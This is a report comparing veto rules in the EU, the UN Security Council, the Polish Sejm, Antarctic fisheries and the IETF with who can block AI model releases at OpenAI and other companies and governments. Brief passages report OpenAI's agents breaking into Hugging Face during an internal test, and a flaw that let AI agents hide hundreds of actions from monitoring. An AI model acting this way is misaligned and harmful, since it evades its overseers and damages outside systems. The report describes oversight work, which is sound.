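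Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, applied this method to 5,183 proposals for binding laws from 1984 to 1994. By the end of 1995 the Council had decided 72% of them. They estimated that proposals took more than 4.8 times as long under unanimity as under majority voting, after allowing for the subject, the type of law, the year and the European Parliament's role. One proposal on VAT exemptions took almost ten years.

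Golub, in *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999), looked only at directives, which set a goal and leave each state to choose how to reach it. He collected 1,262 proposals from 1974 to 1995 and found that the advantage of majority voting shrank sharply in 1979. His estimates imply the following times to adoption, with unanimity before 1979 set at 100:

| | Unanimity | Qualified majority |
|---|---|---|
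| Proposed before 1979 | 100 | 26 |
| Proposed from 1979 | 138 | 120 |

Golub blames the slowdown on Margaret Thatcher, who became Britain's prime minister in 1979 and began a long fight over the budget. The voting rules did not change that year. But his model only compares the years before and after, so its estimate would also include the effects of anything else that changed around then. And if one stubborn government had been the only cause, the others could have outvoted it on proposals that needed only a majority. Wider disagreement among governments, or a reluctance to outvote one another, fits the figures better.

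Golub found no slowdown after Greece joined in 1981 or after Spain and Portugal joined in 1986. This fits the theory that a new veto player does not increase deadlock if its views lie between those of existing ones.

#### Did the veto cause the delay?

Governments kept unanimity for the subjects they were most anxious about, such as tax. Those proposals would probably have taken longer under any rule, so part of the 4.8-fold difference may be due to disagreement rather than the voting rule. Schulz and König partly control for this by subject, and found that proposals outside the EU's core areas of trade, farming, competition and the internal market took between 73% and 195% longer, depending on the core area used for comparison.

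Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, studied 1,616 proposals from 1973 to 1976. After three months, a proposal that needed only a majority was about 70% more likely to pass at any given moment than one that needed unanimity, and after a year it was 125% more likely. The results held up when they allowed for how far apart the governments were on left–right politics and on European integration.

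Not every study finds a difference. *Скорость законодательного процесса в Европейском Союзе количественный анализ* (Kaveshnikov and Domanov, 2022), a Russian study of 1,124 directives that the EU adopted between 1990 and 2019, found that the voting rule had no effect on speed after 2004. An earlier study by Sloot and Verschuren, which Schulz and König criticise, also found no effect. Both studies left out proposals that the Council never adopted, so they missed the worst blockages. That omission can't fully explain the Russian result, which applies only to the years after 2004. The Council may have become better at reaching agreement under unanimity, or more reluctant to use majorities.

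The researchers who do find an effect disagree about the right statistical model. Golub (2007) and König (2008) argued about it in print, but both found that the voting rule affects how quickly decisions are made. Golub also found that extreme differences between governments slow decisions. So the delay seems to come from both the veto and disagreement between governments, but we can't tell from these studies exactly how much each contributes.

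A stalled proposal leaves existing law in force, which suits whichever government likes that law best.

#### A loan and a pipeline

When a decision requires unanimity, one government can stall it over an unrelated dispute. In early 2026, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that EU leaders had already approved. Mediafax's *Adio, Veto! România și alte 10 state vor o revoluție* attributes the block to his dispute with Kyiv over the Druzhba oil pipeline. While the block lasted, it delayed the money and gave Hungary bargaining power.

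Orbán lost an election on 12 April. Later that month, EU countries agreed to release the loan after Hungary withdrew its objection, as Info.sk's *Nemecko žiada koniec práva veta v EÚ* (2026) reported. The unanimity rule did not change, so it alone did not cause the deadlock. But without the rule, Hungary's objection alone could not have held up the loan.

Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) reported that eleven states, including Germany, France and Spain, asked in September for limits on such vetoes. They warned in a letter that without common action "we will have legitimacy but no strength", as quoted in translation in Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. The EU treaty lets governments move foreign policy decisions to majority voting, but only by unanimous agreement. Small states have a reason to refuse,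 because they see the veto as a last defence against larger ones, and none of the three Baltic states signed the letter.

### The Security Council

A substantive UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. Since 1946, these five have cast roughly 300 vetoes, while the Council has passed more than 2,700 resolutions. The Soviet Union and later Russia have cast the most vetoes, followed by the United States. Britain and France have cast none since 1989.

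These totals are a poor measure of who could block what. The Soviet Union cast dozens of vetoes before 1970, while the United States cast none because it and its allies could usually keep an unwelcome draft from getting enough votes to pass. The totals leave out drafts blocked this way.

Other drafts never reach a vote, so the veto count leaves them out. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain dropped a resolution that would have cleared the way for war in Iraq, after France said it would vote against it. The invasion went ahead without the resolution. It isn't clear that France's threat made the difference, because the sponsors may not have had the nine votes needed to pass it.

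When a veto blocks the Council, it takes no action, which generally helps whichever side is ahead in the conflict. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, so the draft clearly failed because of the veto. But the veto did not cause the war, and Russian troops would probably have stayed in Ukraine even if the resolution had passed.

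Counting vetoes can also exaggerate how often institutions stall. Diplomats sometimes put a draft to a vote because they expect a veto and want the other side to take the blame, just as the US Congress sometimes passes bills it expects the president to veto.

### The Polish Sejm

The Sejm, the parliament of Poland and Lithuania, required unanimity. Under the *liberum veto*, or "free veto", a single deputy's objection could stop a bill, end the session and cancel everything the session had already passed. This made it much stronger than a veto over one proposal, because a deputy who disliked a new tax could also cancel weeks of unrelated work.

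The Sejm met about 150 times between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of those sessions, or 35%, passed no laws. Historians attribute 32 of the failures, or 21% of all sessions, to the liberum veto. Others failed for different reasons, such as running out of time.

The failure rate rose steeply over time, which the average doesn't show. Unanimity had been the custom for generations before one deputy first broke up a session, in 1652, by refusing to extend it. Around half of the sessions failed under Augustus II, who ruled for most of the period from 1697 to 1733, and all but one failed under his son, Augustus III.

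When a session collapsed, the old taxes stayed in place and the army stayed small. Powerful nobles who feared a stronger king gained from this, and so did Poland's neighbours. Russia and Prussia paid deputies to break up sessions, and in 1768 Russia had the veto on the most important matters written into a treaty. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, but by 1795 its neighbours had taken all the country's remaining territory.

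Poland's nobles were deeply divided, and majority rule would not have united them, but it would have made sabotage harder. Because decisions required unanimity, a foreign ambassador who wanted to stop everything needed only one willing deputy rather than half the chamber. The veto therefore recorded existing disagreement and also gave outsiders an easy way to create more.

The Sejm functioned for a long time under the unanimity rule before 1652, so the rule did not lead straight to collapse. Deputies' readiness to use the veto changed, and so did who stood to gain when they used it.

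### Antarctic waters

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources manages fishing in the Southern Ocean. It has 27 members and decides important matters by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

The Commission created its first protected area, near the South Orkney Islands, in 2009, and in 2011 agreed on a framework for a wider network. In 2012 the United States and New Zealand proposed a protected area in the Ross Sea. China and Russia resisted for several years, and the members agreed in 2016. By then the sponsors had cut the area from about 2.3 million square kilometres to 1.55 million, allowed some research fishing, and accepted that the protection would expire after 35 years unless the members renewed it.

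Three other large proposals were still unapproved at the end of the Commission's 2025 meeting. It has discussed proposals for East Antarctica since 2012, the Weddell Sea since 2016 and the Antarctic Peninsula since 2018. Most members support them, but China and Russia have repeatedly withheld consent, arguing among other things that the science is not strong enough.

The waters meanwhile stay open to fishing within the Commission's catch limits, which suits countries that fish there or want to keep the option. In 2024 the same rule also ended an existing protection, when the members could not agree to renew a measure that spread the krill catch across several areas. The following year, boats reached the catch limit for the whole region, and the fishery closed months ahead of schedule.

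The veto is the immediate reason the new protected areas don't exist, since a majority would have approved them. But a majority vote might not have protected them either. Under the Commission's convention, a member can exempt its boats from a measure by declaring within 90 days that it won't accept it. A protected area that two major fishing nations ignored would be worth much less than even a smaller one they had agreed to.

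### Why the record misleads in both directions

A dispute over import duties in 1975 shows how a veto can work without anyone casting it. That April, the Commission proposed low duties on 31 farm and fish products, using a treaty article that required only a majority. Ireland objected to several of the fish, and Italy objected to bitter oranges. Golub and Ovádek traced the dispute through the archives.

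Ireland gave way on some products as it became isolated, but held firm on mackerel and herring. The Council then switched the proposal to an article that required unanimity, and passed it in June. The final duty was 15% on mackerel instead of the proposed 12%, and 12% on herring instead of 8%, and oranges were no longer on the list. Someone who read only the official record would see a unanimous decision in two months with no vetoes, and would miss what Ireland and Italy had won.

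This happened repeatedly. Golub and Ovádek found 21 proposals on farm tariffs between 1973 and 1976 that the Commission had based on the article requiring only a majority vote. The Council switched 19 of them to unanimity. Members who can choose the voting rule may care more about that choice than about any single vote.

The Council usually decides by consensus, and Novak (2011) explains that governments also often keep their disagreement out of the official record because they don't want to publicise a defeat. The minutes can therefore show a government as satisfied whether it gave in or got its way before the meeting.

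People who study vetoes tend to pick spectacular deadlocks. The Sejm is famous because the Polish state later ceased to exist. The Ukraine loan made headlines because Orbán blocked it, while hardly anyone outside Brussels notices the unanimous decisions that pass. These cases show how much damage a veto can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often vetoes cause deadlock.

EU historians seem to have made this mistake about the 1960s and 1970s. In 1966, after a French boycott, the member states agreed in the "Luxembourg Compromise" to keep looking for unanimity when a country's very important interests were at stake. Many historians took this to mean that every state had gained a veto over everything, and one wrote that hundreds of proposals never progressed as a result. Yet when the Commission drew up a list in 1974, it found only five proposals that veto threats were improperly blocking.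 The list covers only proposals that formally needed a majority, but five is still very few, since Golub and Ovádek counted 785 proposals in the two years before the Paris summit that December.

Historians made the error partly because they counted votes. One official recalled that the Council held only six to ten majority votes between 1966 and 1974. Golub and Ovádek point out that the possibility of a vote can make a minority settle without one being held. In their data, before the Paris summit, a directive that needed only a majority was about five times as likely to pass at any given moment as one that needed unanimity.

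To measure a veto's effect properly, a researcher would therefore need a full list of proposals, including those considered and dropped. Nobody has such a list for any of these four bodies. The EU studies come closest, but they cover only the Commission's formal proposals, and the Commission has little reason to propose something it knows a government will block.

### Ways around a block

Bodies that live with vetoes for long enough usually find ways to soften them.

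The simplest way to avoid a stall is to let a member abstain without blocking the decision. The UN Security Council has allowed its permanent members to do this since its early years, although the Charter's call for their "concurring votes" seems to require each of them to vote yes. Constructive abstention does the same in EU foreign policy, and the eleven governments that wrote the September letter want more of it. The treaty already allows it, but states hardly use it, according to Petar Tanev, an expert on European politics quoted in The Insider's *Ряд стран ЕС потребовали отказаться от права вето при принятии решений*. A government that blocks a decision to win a concession gains nothing by abstaining.

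Another way around a veto is to move the decision to a body or session where the veto doesn't apply. In 1950 the UN General Assembly gave itself a procedure for taking up threats to peace when a veto blocks the Security Council. It used the procedure in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed drafts on the Suez crisis, and again after Russia's veto in February 2022. On 2 March 2022, 141 countries voted to deplore the invasion of Ukraine and five voted against. The Assembly could draw attention to the invasion, but it can only make recommendations and lacks the Council's binding powers. Polish nobles had a stronger version of this method. They could form a "confederation", and a Sejm that met under one decided by majority, so the liberum veto didn't apply.

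Members can also let the objector stay out. Britain accepted the EU's Maastricht Treaty after winning the right to keep its own currency. When Spain and Italy opposed the language rules for a European patent, 25 other states went ahead without them. The Antarctic convention similarly lets a member opt out of a measure by objecting within 90 days. Opting out is easy with a currency, because other countries can adopt the euro while Britain keeps the pound, but it works badly with a fish stock, because boats from the country that stays out take fish from the same sea.

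#### Answering an objection without satisfying it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, changed the effect of an objection. It has no formal membership, and its working groups avoid voting and look for "rough consensus" instead. Pete Resnick explained this approach in a 2014 memo, RFC 7282.

Suppose an engineer says a proposed protocol will fail on slow networks. The group has to understand the objection and address it. It might fix the design, show that the failure won't happen, or conclude that the problem is real but worth accepting for the sake of something else. If the group has given a proper technical answer, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the engineer still dislikes the result.

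Under this system, even one person can stop a proposal by raising an objection that nobody can answer, but not simply by refusing to agree. The memo says that a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, if the five have found a flaw that the hundred haven't addressed. It also says that five in favour and a hundred against might be, for example if the hundred arrived late and only repeated a point that the group had already dealt with.

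This gives the chair a lot of power, because the chair judges whether the answer was good enough. A chair who wants the standard finished may accept a weak answer. Engineers can appeal, which helps, but the people who hear the appeal have to make the same kind of judgement. Mistakes at the IETF also matter less than at other bodies, since nobody has to use its standards.

### What a product board can learn from this

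The finding that unanimity multiplies delays by 4.8 comes from governments, which have elections to win and distant capitals to consult. A board that approves technical products should not expect the same increase.

The evidence about unused vetoes applies better to AI deployment boards. If a board has never refused a release, comparing the product teams' first plans with the versions it approved can show whether its veto had any effect, as a similar comparison did in the mackerel case.

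As in the Hungarian case, a member might also block a launch to win something unrelated. And someone outside the board who wants to stop every launch needs only one member on their side, as in the Sejm.

A chief executive can usually replace a board member who votes the wrong way, whereas nobody can remove Russia from its permanent seat on the UN Security Council for doing so. A board member's veto is therefore only as strong as her protection against being replaced, regardless of the written rule.

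Disagreements on a product board are also more likely than diplomatic disputes to be about facts. A safety engineer who blocks a launch because of a failed test may well change her mind after a good repair and a second test, whereas more information about the pipeline would not have changed what Orbán wanted from Ukraine. The IETF's practice is therefore a better model for handling technical objections than diplomatic procedures are. The main difference is that engineers can ignore a bad internet standard, while a dangerous product may harm people who never chose to use it. A board therefore has reason to demand a better answer to a serious objection than the IETF would.

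Product teams can also get around a block by taking the decision to the chief executive, or by calling the launch a pilot so that it falls outside the board's remit. If they succeed, the board's minutes will show that it stopped the product even though customers are using it.

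## Who can block an AI release today?

A company's safety framework usually describes the tests a new AI model must pass before release. Whether anyone has a veto depends on who decides if the model has passed, which the framework states less prominently. As of December 2026, a senior executive usually makes that decision, and most groups that review a model's safety can only advise.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a good place to start because it has several layers of review and has written down much of its decision procedure. Two state attorneys general have also published the conditions they attached to its restructuring.

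### How a model gets approved at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to models that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development.

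The route to a release has five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and submit the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report sets out how the harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk would remain.
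4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or recommends stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.

In the fourth step, the group can respond to a request for a full release by recommending a more limited one, as Safety wanted to on the example board. But the chief executive makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

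Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group also cannot "filibuster", a US Senate term for blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the chief executive can release a model while members are still reading the Safeguards Report. The group therefore has less formal power than Britain's House of Lords, which can delay a bill for a year.

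The members also do not need to agree among themselves, because the chair makes any final decision the group needs. If the group had seven members, the chair could recommend a release that the other six opposed, so ordinary members cannot block even the group's advice.

The company's leadership appoints the chair and members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. A member who regularly advises against releases can therefore stay on only if the leaders she has disappointed reappoint her.

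The group does have the final say on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, and a model outside the framework doesn't need a Safeguards Report. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, with some limits for sensitive information, so they could find out that leadership had overruled the group. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions, but the group's recommendation is not on the list of things it will publish.

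#### A rule that depends on who applies it

OpenAI states that it does not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. This rule cannot block a release by itself, because someone has to judge how much risk is too much. Under the framework, the executive who decides on the release also makes that final judgement.

OpenAI may also lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. For amendments to the framework itself, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides, as usual.

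The board "may reverse a decision" by the chief executive or order a different course of action. This wording covers refusals as well as approvals, so the board has an override rather than a veto. If the board does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands.

### Has OpenAI replaced these rules?

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished version by December, so the April 2025 text still appears to be in force.

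The rewrite was overdue by the framework's own standard. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the document before it had one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reported in September that the company had classified its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity without making the update. The April 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but sets no standard for when work could resume.

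OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The earlier reviews are important because a model can do damage before its release. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test.

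The statement is vaguer about who can fail a model at these checks. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board. Under the April 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered deployment. The new wording may be a loose summary of that rule, or it may mean that the group now reviews only some decisions. Even a compulsory review gives someone a veto only if that person can block the model.

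#### The framework written for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. It adds only that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, and it gives no procedure by which that board could refuse a release.

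Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. It leaves out the commitment to halt development at the Critical level, for example, and mostly concerns models that OpenAI has released externally. But it covers risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, while the older framework starts at thousands of deaths or injuries. OpenAI also faces penalties under California law if it fails to follow the newer framework, though a regulator would probably impose them after the release.

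### The committee that can stop a release

The board committee in the November statement is the Safety and Security Committee, and it has much more power than the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee initially had a weaker role. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent board committee with four members, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, it would oversee model launches and could delay one until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

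The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. A nonprofit now controls the for-profit company that develops and sells the models. That company is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and agreed not to object, on certain conditions.

The conditions keep the committee under the nonprofit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model is below the applicable risk thresholds. It can therefore act on dangers that the Preparedness Framework does not track. For instance, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's categories in 2025, but the committee could still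 halt the release of a model that was too good at manipulating people.

The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board. He may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule addresses one problem with the example board, where Product's preferences depended partly on how many customers would get the model.

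#### Permission, or only a brake?

The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) goes further than letting the committee halt releases. It requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

A right to approve and a power to halt can produce different results even if the members vote the same way. Suppose the committee has four members, as it did in 2024, and acts by a majority of three. If a release needs the committee's approval, two doubters can block it, because only two members remain to vote in favour. If the release goes ahead unless the committee halts it, the doubters need a third vote. If the committee never meets, the model is released only when the committee's power is to halt.

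It is unclear which rule OpenAI follows. The wording of the contract was not public when Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026, and neither attorney general's document states how many members must agree. Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and had also asked for more data before its "final review" of other models. This suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release, but not that each one needs a vote.

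The scope of the right is uncertain too, because OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. For example, putting an approved model into a new product could be a commercial or a safety decision. If the company's managers classify such decisions, they can influence which ones reach the committee.

#### Who could overrule the committee

Neither agreement names anyone who can override the committee's decision to halt a release. On paper, the chief executive and the company's board both have to accept it.

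The nonprofit's board, however, created the committee by written resolution and could presumably change the committee's members or powers the same way. Under the memorandum, the board must notify the California attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent.

Although the nonprofit and the company have separate boards, the people who could weaken the committee are largely the same people who oversee the business. In September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. The agreements required at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October, and OpenAI had not yet named one.

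The committee's members are still better protected than those of the Safety Advisory Group, since the chief executive does not appoint them. But they may know less about the models. In 2024, OpenAI planned for company leaders to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. The committee can stop a release only if someone tells it about a problem in time.

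The California Attorney General can enforce the memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court, but the memorandum does not let him halt a model himself. If the company ignored an order to halt a release, he could ask a judge to intervene. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

### Who decides at other companies

At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on deploying a model under the May 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer was an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff reported to both of them on the model's capabilities. Read literally, the policy gave each of them a veto, since neither could approve a model alone.

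If the two officers decided to go ahead, the policy required them to share their decision with Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting, but they did not need approval from either. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. The trust therefore influenced releases indirectly, by choosing directors who could replace the chief executive. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these sign-offs may no longer apply.

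Three other companies published frameworks in February 2025 that also identified a decision-maker, some more precisely than others:

- **Google DeepMind** required "the appropriate corporate governance body" to find the safety case adequate before it made a model generally available, if the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. It listed several internal councils that might review such cases, but no voting rule.
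- **Microsoft** left the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates.
- **Meta** gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. It did not specify how many members of the team had to agree.

Under the 2025 versions of these companies' procedures, a model covered by the rules could not be released until someone approved it. But the people who could refuse were mostly executives who could also approve. Where a group made the decision, outsiders could not tell whether one objection was enough to block a release. The companies may have changed these procedures since.

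### What governments can do

#### A review that companies can decline

In the United States, an order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new models, lasting up to 30 days, and ruled out mandatory licensing. Officials finalised the review framework in August but did not publish it, so the public cannot check what the reviewers examine or how they report a serious problem.

Since the review is voluntary, an unfavourable finding does not block a release. A company that expects one can also decline to take part. The review may still influence a company that values its relationship with the government, and a leaked finding could embarrass it.

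The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026, but Microsoft is not a signatory. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor can report that a company's controls have failed, but that report does not block a release. A board committee might be able to block one, depending on the powers the company gives the committee.

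#### Export controls

On 12 June, ten days after the order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the US Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under the order, any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, needed an approved export licence to use the models, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

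The order formally applied to foreign users, but NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that both models went offline for users worldwide. One likely reason is that a public service can't easily tell which of its customers are foreign. In that case, the power to block some users can in effect block the whole release.

An export order also changes what happens when nobody acts. Before the order, the models were available unless the government intervened. Once it took effect, foreign users had no access unless the government granted a licence or lifted the order. The government lifted it on 30 June.

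The government can sometimes restrict a release just by asking. That June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, while warning that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". The request was not a veto, but OpenAI had good reason to comply because it had just seen a competitor lose access to its customers for more than a week.

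#### The European Commission and the courts

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that does not comply. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

Under the EU AI Act, developers can release a model without the European Commission's approval, and the model stays on the market unless the Commission acts. The Commission is therefore more like a food safety agency, which can recall a product, than a medicines regulator, which must license one before it is sold. Its power covers only the EU market, though a developer might change a model everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions.

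A court could also stop a release. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. He claims that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and wants a judge to order the company to change them. Only the judge can issue that order, so the attorney general cannot block a release himself through the lawsuit. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

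### The assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study AI safety. It linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

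The newsletter thezvi set out many of the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
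| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to find and correct problems during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The reported terms cover what the assessors may examine, whom they may talk to and what they may publish. They don't give assessors a vote or any other say over a release, and they don't require OpenAI to wait for a report before it launches a model. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Transluce still wouldn't take part in those decisions.

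Most of the public criticism has been about access. OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

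Better access would help the assessors find problems, but it would not give them a veto. An ordinary employee can read internal messages and talk to any colleague, but can't stop a launch.

#### The power to publish

The assessors can tell the public what they find, within limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

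This improves on a pilot that METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, ran at OpenAI in July and August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

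Even so, the pilot shows that people without a veto can make a company safer. The evaluators found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

Publication works less well against a release that is only weeks away. Apollo's team will be at OpenAI for four months, and the company could launch a model in that time. thezvi also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check would particularly help the Safety and Security Committee, which otherwise relies heavily on what the company tells it.

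### Which of these powers are vetoes?

The table compares the rules at OpenAI with the powers of the outside bodies.

| Rule or body | Who proposes | Who advises | Who can block | Who can override | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Staff, through their reports | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board | No release |
| OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general | The company | Not specified | Safety and Security Committee | Nobody named | Unclear |
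| OpenAI's embedded assessors | The company | The four assessors | None of the assessors | Not applicable | Release can go ahead |
| US voluntary review | The company, if it takes part | Government reviewers | None of the reviewers | Not applicable | Release can go ahead |
| White House Accord | The company | Outside auditor | Depends on the company's board committee | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
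| US export controls | The company or user seeking a licence | Not specified | Commerce Department | Commerce can lift its own order; courts can review it | Available before an order; closed to foreign users after one |
| EU AI Act | The company | Independent scientific panel | European Commission | EU courts | Model stays on the market |

Inside OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee comes closest to holding a veto in the strict sense. It can halt a release, but neither agreement lets it force the company to launch a model. It is unclear how secure this power is, because the nonprofit's board could probably reduce it and the contract behind it is not public.

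The chief executive can approve a release as well as refuse one, so he has more than a veto. Executives at Microsoft and Meta had the same power under their 2025 frameworks. Anthropic's two-person rule of that year created vetoes, but the chief executive held one of them.

Among the outsiders, the Commerce Department and the European Commission have binding power to block a release, each within its own territory or for a particular group of users. Neither can make a company offer a model. Companies can challenge both in court, but an order may have its intended effect long before a judge rules on it. The government reviewers and the embedded assessors have no veto, nor does an auditor under the accord.

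The two kinds of veto also apply at different times. OpenAI's committee has explicit power to halt a release, but the agreements do not mention withdrawing a model already in service. The committee's general power to require safety measures might cover a withdrawal, but the company might argue that it doesn't. The Commission can order a withdrawal, and the Commerce Department took two models offline days after launch. But a company does not need approval from either before releasing a model to the American or European public.

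## What happened when someone tried to block an AI release?

Enough is publicly known to reconstruct four disputes over AI releases. In 2022, Microsoft tested a model without clearance from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another model. That September, OpenAI called off a release it had planned for October.

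| Model | Who wanted to release it | Who objected | Objector's formal power | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft | OpenAI, reportedly | Unclear | The test went ahead | No known delay |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | US Commerce Department | Binding order | Both went offline, then returned on conditions | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI | Two White House offices | None | About 20 partners first, then the public | 13 days |
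| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Not known | Not known | OpenAI cancelled the release | No end date |

### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft (2023) described it to the British government before a summit on AI safety. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in a later product. Staff wrote up the risks they had found and what they had done about them, and the board examined these records. Microsoft did not describe a voting rule, so outsiders can't tell whether either company could refuse approval alone.

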